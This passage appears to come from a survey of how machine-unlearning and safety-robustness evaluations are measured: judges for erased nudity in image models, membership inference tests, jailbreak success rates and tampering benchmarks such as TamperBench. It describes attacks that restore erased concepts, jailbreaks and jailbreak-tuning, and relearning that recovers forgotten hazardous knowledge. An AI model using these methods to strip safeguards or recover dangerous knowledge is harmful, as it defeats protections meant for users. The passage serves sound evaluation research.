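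The missed images matter more for the zeros in the table. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the strict rule found no explicit images in 118 cases for VisualErase, while NudeNet flagged 36. Zero detections in that many cases is compatible with a detection rate of up to 2.5%. If the rule misses four in every 19 explicit images, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%. That is still far below NudeNet's 30.5%, but the estimate assumes that the rule works as well on this model's images as on the 83 labelled ones. A judge's error rates can differ between image models, as they can between language models.

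Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of nudity. Xiang and colleagues show eight of NudeNet's supposed mistakes, and the causes they list include armour, puppets, covered people and male torsos. Flagging a puppet is plainly an error, but flagging a bare male chest is an error only by their definition. The nine-part list counts it as a success, so the 30.5% partly reflects correct detections under a broader definition.

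The strict rule also lowers the original model's rate. Without any attack, that model produces recognisable nudity on 35.6% of the prompts, compared with 94.1% under NudeNet, so an attack that fully restored the original behaviour might score about 40% instead of 100%. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, ESD's score is 14% of the original model's by the strict rule (5.6 / 39.8) and 76% by NudeNet. Dividing by the original model's rate narrows the ratio between ESD's two scores from about 14 to about 5, but the choice of rule still changes how well ESD appears to work.

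Even this calculation is rough, because the rows seem to come from different numbers of prompts. ESD's two percentages match 108 and 8 cases out of 142, but neither matches a whole number out of 118. The original model's 39.8% does match a whole number out of 118.

NudeNet can also give a lower count than another classifier. Kim and colleagues scored models on nudity prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. They used NudeNet and ImageGuard, a classifier built on a multimodal language model. For ESD without an attack, the rate was 8.00% with ImageGuard and 3.00% with NudeNet. For the original model, it was 51.00% with ImageGuard and 29.67% with NudeNet. Komaei Koma and colleagues' two classifiers also disagreed in this direction about ESD. Replacing NudeNet with a newer classifier can therefore raise or lower the rate, depending on the threshold,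 the list and the definition that the new classifier applies.

Changing the classifier can also change how methods rank. With ImageGuard, RECE, which edits a model's weights with a closed-form calculation, has the lowest rate (6.33%) of the five existing methods in Kim and colleagues' comparison. With NudeNet, RECE's rate is 4.67% and three of the other methods have lower rates, including ESD at 3.00%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 images. In that case, NudeNet would have flagged 14 images for RECE and 9 for ESD, too few to rank the two methods.

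### Collapsed images that pass as safe

A nudity detector gives the same negative result for a clothed person as for an image with no recognizable content. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports that NudeNet and Q16, a more general classifier for inappropriate images, often rate the noise from a collapsed model as safe. The paper's own method steers the image during generation and leaves the weights unchanged, so it isn't unlearning in the strict sense, but researchers score such methods in the same way.

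A model can get a perfect erasure score from classifiers even when it has become much worse at following ordinary prompts. The CeFlune team ran SAeUron, a method that suppresses selected internal features of the model, on six concepts (nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects). The classifiers found none of the erased concepts in any image. But the average CLIPScore, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, was 14.07 on ordinary captions, compared with 25.75 for the original model. After Van Gogh's style was erased, the model also produced no recognisable apple, cup, sofa, bicycle or dog in any test image.

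A failed attack on such a model would not be evidence of robustness, just as it would not be for a language model that can only write gibberish. SAeUron may do better with other settings.

Kil and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no decision with four categories. A vision-language model labels each image as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or not relevant to the prompt. Collapsed images go in the last category, so they no longer count as safe. A tester could still compute a success rate from the unsafe categories, but would have to say whether partly unsafe images count as successes.

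Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet flags blurred bodies, while Kil and colleagues found that it does not flag noise. These findings are compatible, probably because a blurred body keeps its outline and skin colour, and noise has neither. NudeNet's errors therefore depend on how an erased model fails, so a method that blurs bodies will look less robust than it is, and one that collapses into noise will look more robust.

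### One attack on one method in several papers

Many papers include both UnlearnDiffAtk and ESD, so the pairing is useful for comparison. Three of the papers discussed here give a separate rate for nudity. The next table compares their results, again as percentages, and includes the original model's rate under the same attack. The numbers of prompts in the two rows from *VisualErase* and the one from Kim and colleagues are inferred from the percentages.

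| Source | Counting rule | Prompts | Original model | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | NudeNet at 0.45 | Apparently 142 for ESD | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| TICoE team | NudeNet at 0.6, nine parts | From I2P | Not given | 71 |
| Kim and colleagues | ImageGuard is the main evaluator | Apparently 95 | 70.5 | 12.6 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Strict rule | Apparently 142 for ESD | 39.8 | 5.6 |

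All three papers present these rates as their own measurements, not figures copied from earlier work. Xiang and colleagues must have had the images, since they scored them twice. The TICoE team say they evaluated every method on every task, and Kim and colleagues compared only methods with available settings or weights.

The attack budget is harder to compare. Neither *VisualErase* nor *Beyond Text Prompts* states how many search steps the attack took. The CeFlune paper uses each attack's public configuration or default settings, but it reports UnlearnDiffAtk's success against ESD only as an average over six concepts (58.11%).

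The counting rule alone can produce the whole range in the table. The highest and lowest rates, 70.5 points apart, come from the same attack in the same paper. But this doesn't show that counting rules explain the differences between the papers.

The two highest rates look consistent. The TICoE team used a higher threshold than Xiang and colleagues, which should lower the rate, and got a rate about five points lower. If both used around 142 prompts, that gap would be about one standard error, so it could also be due to chance.

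The agreement may still be a coincidence, because the papers differ in the opposite direction before the attack. The unattacked ESD model scored 37% in the TICoE team's test, despite their higher threshold, and 21.2% in Xiang and colleagues' test. The TICoE team also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Xiang and colleagues used version 1.4. Xiang and colleagues count a case as a success if either the ordinary or the attacked image is positive, so an attack can't score below the unattacked model on the same cases.

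Prompts are a likely cause of the difference in rates before the attack. One of the TICoE team's sample nudity prompts asks for a half-body portrait of a woman in a designer outfit. A picture of her with a bare midriff would count as nude under their rule. The CeFlune team had ChatGPT write prompts and kept those for which NudeNet flagged all five trial images from the original model. ESD scored 31.5% on these prompts, lower than the TICoE team's 37%, although the CeFlune team used the same list of body parts and a lower threshold.

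Kim and colleagues' 12.6% is much harder to reconcile with the others because it is about 63 points below Xiang and colleagues' NudeNet result. Their use of ImageGuard probably doesn't explain the gap, since ImageGuard flagged more images than NudeNet in Kim and colleagues' own test. Dividing by the original model's rate only narrows the gap to 58 points, with ESD at 18% of the original's rate in Kim and colleagues' paper and 76% in Xiang and colleagues' paper.

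The rates for the original model may help explain the difference. An attack that searches for a new prompt against each model should nearly always make an unprotected model produce nudity, and in Xiang and colleagues' test it did so every time. Kim and colleagues report only 70.5%, and they describe UnlearnDiffAtk as one of several adversarial benchmarks. They may have used a fixed list of prompts that someone had optimised against another model. Such prompts would be weaker against ESD, and the result would measure how well the attack transfers rather than how well it works when optimised against ESD. This is an inference, so most of the 63-point difference remains unexplained.

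Results for Van Gogh's style don't depend on a nudity detector. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against ESD in 32% of cases for Xiang and colleagues, 16% for the TICoE team and 1.05% for Kim and colleagues. The first two percentages would fit 50 prompts each. If both teams used that many, the gap between their rates is about 1.9 standard errors and could just about be chance. Kim and colleagues' rate corresponds to one success in 95 and is far lower than either. Their rates are low for both nudity and Van Gogh's style, which need quite different classifiers. This suggests that the cause is the attack or the prompts.

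The CeFlune team's average of 58.11% covers six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, tench, parachutes and garbage trucks. The TICoE team attacked four of these, and its results for them average 56.75%. The averages are close, but the TICoE team's four rates range from 16% to 76%, so two papers could report the same average even if their rates differed for every concept.

A second attack on ESD gives a clearer example of a gap that counting rules can't explain. P4D also uses the model's weights to search for a prompt. Its success rate for nudity was 85% in the TICoE team's test and 69.0% in Xiang and colleagues' when they scored it with NudeNet. The CeFlune team report an average of 6.88% over their six concepts. Even if every success had been for nudity, the nudity rate would be at most

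6 × 6.88% = 41.3%.

The attack success rate in the CeFlune paper is at least 43 points below the rate in the TICoE paper. CeFlune's rule uses the same nine body parts and a lower threshold, so it would have given an equal or higher rate on the same images. The entire gap must therefore come from something else, such as the prompts, the attack settings or the ESD checkpoint.

P4D's low success rate against ESD may be due to the attack producing unusable images in this setup. The images had little to do with the original prompts: their average CLIPScore in the CeFlune team's test was 11.20, compared with 24.79 for UnlearnDiffAtk's. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that ESD would resist a working version of P4D.

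## Why do membership inference tests disagree about the same method?

A membership inference attack needs no judge, because the tester already knows which examples the model trained on. Even so, two attacks on the same method can give quite different results. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, ran two against SCRUB, which trains an image classifier to depart from its original predictions on the forget set and keep them on the retain set. The first attack was right less than 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The second attack's advantage over chance was two to three times as large.

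### What the attacker has to guess

In a membership inference test, a developer trains a model, unlearns the forget set, and tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a forgotten example or one the model never saw. The attacker has to tell which it is from the model's output. Classifiers are usually more confident about images they trained on. Before any unlearning, both of Hayes and colleagues' attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After perfect unlearning, the model would treat a forgotten image like an unseen one, and the attacker could only guess.

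An attack score of 50% is the right target only if the forgotten and unseen examples are otherwise alike. It is safer to compare the score with that of the same attack on a model retrained without the forget set. If the attack scores 53% on the retrained model, the extra 3 points can't come from leftover training data, and an unlearned model shouldn't be expected to get closer to 50%.

The retrained baseline matters for single images too. In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) retrained a classifier without the forget set, starting from ten different sets of initial weights. Their attack was right 49% of the time on average, yet it flagged 10% of the forget set as training data in all ten models. Random guessing would flag about 0.1% of images all ten times. An image that an attack flags every time may therefore just be unusual.

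### One threshold or a separate test for each example

The cheaper design, which Hayes and colleagues call a population attack, treats all examples alike:

1. Run the unlearned model on the forget set and on equally many unseen examples, and record its prediction error on each.
2. Using half of these examples, find the error threshold that best separates the two groups.
3. Apply that threshold to the other half and count the correct guesses.

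Applying one confidence threshold to every example takes only one model, but it ignores how much examples differ in difficulty. Suppose a model is 95% confident about an easy image if it never saw it and 99% confident if it saw and then unlearned it. For a hard image, the figures are 20% and 50% (all invented). A threshold of 70% always flags the easy image and never flags the hard one, so the attacker does no better than chance on either. Separate thresholds of 97% and 35% would get both right.

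The per-example design builds a separate test for every image. It comes from the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed for ordinary models. The version for unlearning, U-LiRA, works like this for one image:

1. Train many reference models on random parts of the data, so that some include the image and others don't.
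2. Unlearn the image from the models that included it.
3. Record each model's confidence p in the correct label and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which brings the values closer to a bell curve.
4. Fit one bell curve to the models that unlearned the image and another to the models that never saw it.
5. Find the heights of the two curves at the value given by the model under attack.

The estimated chance that the image was in the training data is

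height of "unlearned" curve / (height of "unlearned" curve + height of "never seen" curve).

For the hard image above, the curves are centred on log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 and log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the attacked model's confidence is 40%, the estimate is 0.83. The attacker therefore correctly calls it a training image, whereas the 70% threshold would have missed it.

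Some *Deep Unlearn* results show how badly a single threshold can fail. Bad Teacher trains a model to imitate a randomly initialised one on the forget set. On CIFAR-100, the model then classified 68% of forgotten images correctly, but only 54% of unseen ones. An attacker who labelled every correctly classified image as forgotten would be right (68 + 46) / 2 = 57% of the time. The threshold on prediction error was right only 48% of the time. Bad Teacher probably lowered the model's confidence on forgotten images that it still classified correctly, which would put their errors between those of easy and hard unseen images.

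### Why an average can hide exposed examples

Suppose a tester has 1,000 forgotten examples and 1,000 unseen ones. The attack recognises 20 of the forgotten examples with certainty and guesses on all the others. Its accuracy is

(20 + 490 + 500) / 2,000 = 50.5%.

Unlearning has failed completely for the 20 people behind those examples, even though the average looks harmless. Another attack might be right 50.5% of the time on every example, which would give the same average but reveal nothing reliable about anyone.

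The two attacks differ in their true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. If the tester allows one false alarm among the 1,000 unseen examples (0.1%), the first attack finds its 20 certain cases and about one more by luck. Its true-positive rate is then 2.1%, compared with about 0.1% for the second attack.

Carlini and colleagues found that a simple error threshold was right 60% of the time on a CIFAR-10 classifier, but identified no training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It was good only at recognising images from outside the training set. The area under the ROC curve can mislead in the same way as accuracy, because much of it comes from false-positive rates that no attacker would accept.

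The low-error measure can also be unstable. With 250 unseen examples, a 1% false-positive rate allows two or three false alarms, so the threshold depends on a handful of images. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the set of examples flagged at very low false-positive rates changes considerably between runs, although the overall ranking of examples remains informative.

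These tests also usually assume that half of the candidates are members. An attack with a 10% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate is then correct for about 91% of the examples it flags. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, it is correct for about 9%.

Test results also depend on how the threshold is set. An auditor can set it using the true answers, while a real attacker has to estimate it from reference models. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that attack performance depends heavily on this choice and on the measure of success.

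### Do both designs rank methods in the same order?

Hayes and colleagues found that U-LiRA generally did better than the population attack, but unlearning methods came out in a similar order under both. They trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per classifier, each with 200 images from one class. They suggest that an attack that needs little compute may be enough to tell which of two methods is better. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) uses this finding to justify testing its additions to existing methods with simple attacks only.

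An attack that takes little compute can't rank methods that all score near chance, though. Cadet and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine combinations of dataset and model, with ten initialisations each. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, 15 methods produced usable models, and the population attack scored between 48% and 51% on 12 of them. Each method's settings had also been chosen from 300 configurations, partly by how well they resisted this kind of attack, which makes scores near 50% less impressive.

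They then ran U-LiRA on the best performers, using only CIFAR-10 and ResNet models. Two methods did well under both designs: Masked Small Gradients, which resets the weights with the smallest gradients, and Convolution Transpose, which transposes the convolutional filters and retrains on the retain set. We can infer little about how the other methods rank, because the weaker performers were not evaluated with U-LiRA, the stronger test.

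Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, found less agreement. Their per-example test, RULI, resembles U-LiRA but deliberately targets "vulnerable" images, which LiRA can identify with high confidence before any unlearning. They compared it with a population attack on a vision transformer fine-tuned on TinyImageNet. One of the methods, ℓ1-sparse, removes small weights and then fine-tunes on the retain set. The table gives the attacks' accuracy in percent:

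| Forgotten images | Population attack, ℓ1-sparse | Population attack, SCRUB | RULI, ℓ1-sparse | RULI, SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.8 | 49.8 | 54.4 | 57.0 |
| Vulnerable only | 55.1 | 52.4 | 56.0 | 61.5 |
| Vulnerable, mixed with others | 54.7 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 63.6 |

In the first two rows, SCRUB looks safer than ℓ1-sparse under the population attack and less safe under RULI. Each figure comes from 500 images and has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the population attack's gaps are too small to rank the methods. RULI's gap is clearer for vulnerable images. When the forget set contained only these images, RULI identified 23.9% of them after SCRUB and 12.4% after ℓ1-sparse, at a 5% false-positive rate. The population attack seems to have missed a real difference between the methods.

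### Which forgotten examples to test

Most evaluations choose the forget set at random, and Naderloui and colleagues argue that this makes unlearning look safer than it is. They classified 627 of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images (2.5%) as vulnerable. A random forget set of 200 images would contain about five, too few to affect the average much.

They therefore put vulnerable images into a forget set with less vulnerable ones and scored the attack on the vulnerable images alone. For GA+, which follows gradient ascent with training on the retain set, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives was 7% with random images, 22.75% with this mixture and 6% when every forgotten image was vulnerable. They suspect that averaging the gradients of easy and hard images in a mixed batch leaves the hard ones insufficiently unlearned. When they grouped images by how strongly the model had memorised them, SCRUB's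 rate fell to 3%, which supports this explanation.

The composition of the forget set can also change which method looks worse. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, had a rate of 21% when the forget set contained only vulnerable images, more than three times GA+'s. With the mixture, its rate was 18.5%, lower than GA+'s. These figures come from single runs.

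A comparison averaged over ten runs separates the choice of images from the choice of attack. It gives the true-positive rate at 1% false positives for SCRUB on CIFAR-10:

| Forgotten images tested | U-LiRA | RULI |
|---|---|---|
| Random images from one class | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Vulnerable images in a mixture | 8.6% | 11.8% |

Changing the images made far more difference than changing the attack. Two papers could report 1% and 12% for SCRUB on the same dataset, even if both used a per-example test.

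Small changes to unlearning also affect test results. Naderloui and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 settings on CIFAR-100, which meant one fewer unlearning step, and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives rose to 24.5%. They don't name the method or give the earlier rate, so the size of the increase is unknown.

However, unlearning for longer can make the removed data easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues tried to remove random strings from the language model PaLM 2 by fine-tuning it on the remaining data. The strings were hardest to detect after two epochs, but by the tenth they were as easy to detect as before unlearning, because the model's error on them had become unusually high.

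### Unseen by which model?

Many papers compare an unlearned model with a retrained one only by accuracy. In Naderloui and colleagues' mixed test, the accuracy of GA+ and SCRUB on the forget set differed from the retrained model's by almost the same amount (7.75 and 7.5 points), but the attack's true-positive rate was 22.75% for GA+ and 8.5% for SCRUB.

RULI asks two questions that other tests tend to combine. For privacy, it asks whether an attacker can distinguish forgotten images from unseen ones using the unlearned model. For efficacy, it asks whether the unlearned model's output on a forgotten image can be distinguished from a retrained model's. The attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs, was:

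| Method | Privacy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 54.4% | 81.1% |
| SCRUB | 65.5% | 67.4% |

Lower is better in both columns, so ℓ1-sparse does better on privacy but worse on efficacy. It seems to have changed the model's behaviour well beyond the forget set. In a related test, the unlearned model's accuracy on vulnerable images it was not meant to forget was 45.1%, compared with 96.2% after retraining. If unlearning lowers accuracy on forgotten and unseen images alike, an attacker can't tell the two apart, even though the model behaves very differently from a retrained one.

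The same thing happened with Masked Small Gradients in *Deep Unlearn*. The population attack scored exactly 50% on CIFAR-100, but the unlearned model correctly classified only 38% of the forgotten images and the same share of unseen images. The retrained model correctly classified 55% of each.

Naderloui and colleagues criticise U-LiRA for taking its "never seen" curve from retrained models, since unlearning also changes a model's output on images it never saw. The algorithm printed by Hayes and colleagues does use retrained models for that curve, but in their CIFAR-10 experiment both curves apparently came from models that had been through unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues wrote their own U-LiRA code from the printed algorithm, so the original code might have given somewhat different scores in the RULI paper's comparison.

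### What reference models cost

Following U-LiRA literally would require training, unlearning and retraining many times for every image. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) describes this as computationally infeasible in most cases and explains the usual shortcut, which is to use each reference model for many images. Even with this shortcut, Hayes and colleagues needed 10,240 unlearned models for each method.

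Other papers have reduced the computation in different ways. *Attribute-to-Delete* uses 50 trained models instead of 256. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) keeps 128 reference models and 128 models to attack, but samples fewer forget sets. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) trains three reference models and reports U-LiRA accuracies from 67.7% to 98.3% for different methods.

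These tests are all called U-LiRA, but some are more precise than others. The attack estimates the width of each bell curve, and the typical error in that estimate is about 6% with 128 values from a true bell curve and about 46% with three. A badly estimated curve usually weakens the attack, so a low score from a few reference models is poor evidence of privacy.

Reference models also use computing time that could go to running more seeds. Once they have been made, testing another model produced in the same way takes little computing time, but every new unlearning method, or new setting for an old one, requires unlearning all the reference models again. Repeating Hayes and colleagues' design for the 18 methods in *Deep Unlearn* would take 184,320 unlearning runs on a single dataset, not counting any search for good settings. With the population attack, Cadet and colleagues needed 310 runs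 per method, including one for each of the ten initialisations.

RULI's developers estimate that a test with 1,200 target images takes about 36 times as much compute as training one reference model, compared with 270 times for U-LiRA. But RULI's main comparison of four methods on CIFAR-10 uses one training and unlearning run, and the ten-run averages cover only two methods. So few runs give little protection against the training-seed variance that Lanyon and colleagues measured, or against spreads as large as those in the SUPREME experiments.

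Even the order of the training data can change a test's result for an individual image. Hayes and colleagues made 100 models that had all unlearned the same image and differed only in data order. U-LiRA gave an average probability above 0.9 that the image had been in the training data, but it was wrong on ten of the models.

Training even a small set of reference models takes a lot of compute when they are large language models. In the PaLM 2 experiment, Hayes and colleagues could train only ten for each curve, and even that was possible only because they fine-tuned an existing model on about 1,300 examples. U-LiRA was still right at least 80% of the time on forgotten private details and false answers, far more often than the population attack.

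## What must be reported before two rates can be compared?

Two tests called U-LiRA can differ in how much they detect, and "attack success rate" covers an even wider range of measurements. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for using a difference between rates to claim that one system is safer or one attack is stronger. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the quantities the rates estimate. The second is that each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

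A clinical trial illustrates conceptual coherence. Nobody would call a new treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Published attack results often contain similar mismatches that are harder to spot.

### The quantity behind a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues write mainly about jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings that get a model to comply with harmful requests. They describe an attack test by a threat model with three parts: a success criterion s that gives the correct verdict on any output, a distribution of goals from which the test prompts are a sample, and the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can afford. A tester never has s itself, only a judge that approximates it. The published rate is an estimate of an underlying probability. With one attempt per prompt, that probability is

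α₁ = P(s = 1 for the single output),

where P is taken over prompts drawn from the distribution. If the attacker has K attempts and needs only one success, it becomes

α_K = P(s = 1 for at least one of K outputs).

Researchers publish estimates of both as "attack success rate". The main example in the paper is a 2023 study in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their own attack, Generation Exploitation, with GCG on Llama-2-13B-Chat. They reported 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation varies how the model samples its output. It used 49 sampling configurations with eight outputs each, so every prompt had 392 chances, and a scoring model picked the most promising output for the judge. GCG had one output per prompt. If a single output has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed with probability

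1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

The gap between 89% and 31% therefore can't show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving GCG 392 attempts, using prompts from different stages of its search.

They also repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 outputs per prompt from each configuration. The success rate for a single output stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where sampling is most random, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many prompts but raised the chance slightly above zero on others, and 49 attempts can turn a small chance into a probable success.

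In another test, 83% of 160 unmodified prompts succeeded at least once when each was sent to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model. The two results came from different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but the test shows that any attack that gets many attempts must be compared with repeating the unmodified prompt as many times.

"Best attack" is ambiguous too. Suppose two attack configurations each recover 50 of 100 forgotten answers, with no overlap. The best single configuration scores 50%, but choosing the better configuration for each question gives 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the first calculation and others use it for the second.

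Even when the quantities match, a rate may not measure what it is meant to measure. One review examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activity. It found that complying with one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. A high success rate on those prompts is weak evidence about political misuse, just as a high score on questions outside the forget set is weak evidence about unlearning.

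### One model, two attacks

Chouldechova and colleagues leave out attacks that change a model's weights, because these need a different formal setup. But their two conditions extend naturally to relearning, where the "goal" is a forgotten item and the conditions include the attack data and settings. As a test case, the table gives Chen and colleagues' results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, measured as extraction strength after two attacks that use different data and averaged over three forget-set sizes. FRP is the more resistant of the two versions they tested.

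| Attack data | RMU | FRP | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 0.123 | 0.096 | 0.071 |
| Forget and retain sets | 0.755 | 0.147 | 0.082 |

The retain set makes up at least 90% of TOFU, so the two attacks take almost the same number of steps. Both RMU figures can be correct because 0.123 measures recovery after fine-tuning on permitted data alone, while 0.755 measures recovery when the attacker also has the forgotten data.

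Suppose one paper published only RMU's 0.123 and another only FRP's 0.147. Comparing them would fail the first condition, and a reader would conclude that RMU was slightly more resistant, although FRP has the lower score under either attack.

Comparing the methods within a row meets the first condition but may not meet the second. After both attacks, utility was 0.664 for RMU and about 0.57 for FRP, so FRP's low score may partly reflect weaker general ability. The control's scores make it unlikely that RMU's 0.755 comes mostly from new learning.

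An identical procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer who accidentally trains a new model on a benchmark's questions, so the benchmark no longer measures the same ability. A fair comparison can also use different procedures. For example, a fair test of toxic speech in English and French needs different prompts. Similarly, two attacks with different learning rates can both estimate the most that an attacker with a given budget could recover.

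### A fixed attack and a tuned one

Ataee and Triantafillou used a fixed relearning budget on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Average accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity and cybersecurity questions rose by 27.4 percentage points for RMU and 30.2 for its variant Adaptive RMU. It rose by at most 1.2 points for three methods that had badly damaged the model, including gradient ascent. A ranking by recovery alone would put those three among the most resistant.

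They detect such cases by checking how much unlearning changed the model's sensitivity to ordinary text. A large change suggests that a low recovery score comes from collapse. This check makes the fixed attack's results easier to interpret, but it can't show what a better-tuned attack would recover.

The developers of *TamperBench* tune the attack to each model instead. They tested 21 open-weight language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against nine attacks. Most of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful or harmless examples. For each pair of model and attack, software called Optuna runs 40 trials, using the results of earlier trials to choose later settings. The ranges include:

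- learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³
- six maximum lengths, from 16 to 1,024 steps
- constant or cosine schedules
- three prompt formats
- four ranks for attacks that use LoRA

The search maximizes the StrongREJECT score, which rates harmful replies from 0 to 1 by whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. Before choosing the best trial, the developers discard any in which accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, falls by more than 10% of its starting value. They then report the highest score across all attacks as the worst case, along with the average across malicious attacks.

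All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. The strongest attack was usually a form of "jailbreak-tuning", in which the harmful training examples also contain a jailbreak phrase. One version had the highest score for 14 of the models. TAR's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

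The utility limit changed which attacks counted. When the developers removed it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Such a model may comply with a dangerous request but give a useless answer.

The limit works less well for TAR, because it is relative to the defended model's accuracy, which is 18%. Ten per cent of that is 1.8 percentage points, and *TamperBench* measures accuracy on 560 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. Asking the same questions before and after the attack reduces the noise, but whether a trial passes could still depend on chance.

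The score also depends on the judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score under malicious attacks was 0.85 when GPT-4o-mini applied the StrongREJECT criteria and 0.76 with a smaller model trained for the task. The reported score is also the one the search maximised, so luck inflates it somewhat. One attack, which optimises artificial input vectors, had no search because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. This may partly explain its milder results.

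*TamperBench* mainly tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests, so its scores don't measure whether unlearned knowledge comes back. Its procedure would also work for unlearning if a measure of recovered knowledge replaced StrongREJECT.

### What papers release

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) reviewed 49 papers on unlearning for image classifiers, published between 2019 and 2024 in leading venues. Of these, 28 (57.1%) released code, 15 (30.6%) did not, and 6 (12.2%) were purely theoretical. It is unclear why the theoretical papers were included, since the selection criteria required experiments. Without them, 15 of 43 papers (35%) did not release code.

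The review also checked whether the instructions for the released code covered the software environment, the commands to run and how to change the settings. They covered all three in 42.9% of cases, some in 50.0% and none in 7.1%. Instructions were therefore incomplete or missing in 57.1% of cases, although the introduction to *MUBox* gives this share as 50.0%. Only 12 of the 43 experimental papers came with code and full instructions, and Li and colleagues note that even these did not always cover every experiment.

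These figures are for image classifiers, and papers on language models may do better or worse. Released code also doesn't guarantee that a result can be reproduced. Submission rules leave authors considerable freedom. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) reprints NeurIPS guidelines that call for "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility" but don't require code. A released checkpoint or a detailed description is acceptable. Under the code guidelines in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026), authors should give the exact command and environment, but a lack of code alone is not normally a reason to reject a paper.

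### A reporting record

The following record would let a reader check both of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions for an attack on an unlearned model.

| Item | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned checkpoint | The exact file, with a checksum, and its scores before the attack | One method can produce checkpoints that recover very different amounts |
| Attack settings | Every setting, including defaults, and the ranges and number of trials searched | A weak attack can make unlearning look robust |
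| Code | The code version, library versions and hardware | Defaults change, and reference code can contain errors |
| Seeds | The number used at each stage | More attack seeds say nothing about variation between trained models |
| Runs | The score of every run, including failures | Readers can then calculate the mean, the maximum or the spread |
| Selection | How the tester chose the configuration and attacked checkpoint, and on which questions | The best of many scores is partly luck |
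| Scoring | The rule, threshold and judge, with human agreement for each model | Judges make different mistakes on different models |
| Outputs | The raw replies, or question-level scores if the replies are unsafe | Others can apply a different judge or threshold |
| Utility | Scores on the same general test before and after the attack | Low recovery may mean that the model is broken |
| Reference model | The same attack on a model that never saw the forget set | It separates recovery from new learning |

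Records of individual runs and replies are hard to replace later. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their paper because the logs from existing studies weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates. They also found that papers often define attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the released code.

*RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) is a useful example of how to report seeds. It lists separate seeds for splitting the data, choosing the forget set, training and unlearning. Cosma and Finke also train each reference model with the same seed as the original. The similarity between the two models' internal representations averaged 0.993, where 1 is identical, but it was 0.431 between reference models trained with different seeds. A tester who compares internal representations needs to know whether the reference model shares the original's training seed,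 because differences caused by the seeds could otherwise look like effects of unlearning.

A paper can state its selection rule in a sentence or two. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the attacker trains on 80% of the forget set and the test uses the other 20%. For the WMDP tests, the attack lasts 100 epochs, and the published result is the highest average accuracy over any ten-epoch window. Averaging reduces the effect of a single lucky evaluation, but a wide window can hide a brief, real peak, so the window's width should be reported too.

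Sondej and colleagues adjust the learning rate so that recovery levels off within ten epochs. A published curve that has levelled off is good evidence that the attack didn't stop too early, though recovery might level off at a higher score with a different learning rate.

### The record for one published attack

Chen and colleagues report their main attack on RMU in unusual detail, which makes it a good example. The table covers the 1-billion-parameter Llama model after it unlearned 10% of the TOFU authors. The attack uses the forget and retain sets together.

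| Item | Reported | Missing from the setup and protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned checkpoint | RMU with OpenUnlearning defaults; extraction strength 0.056, utility 0.577 | Anything that distinguishes it from the other RMU checkpoint |
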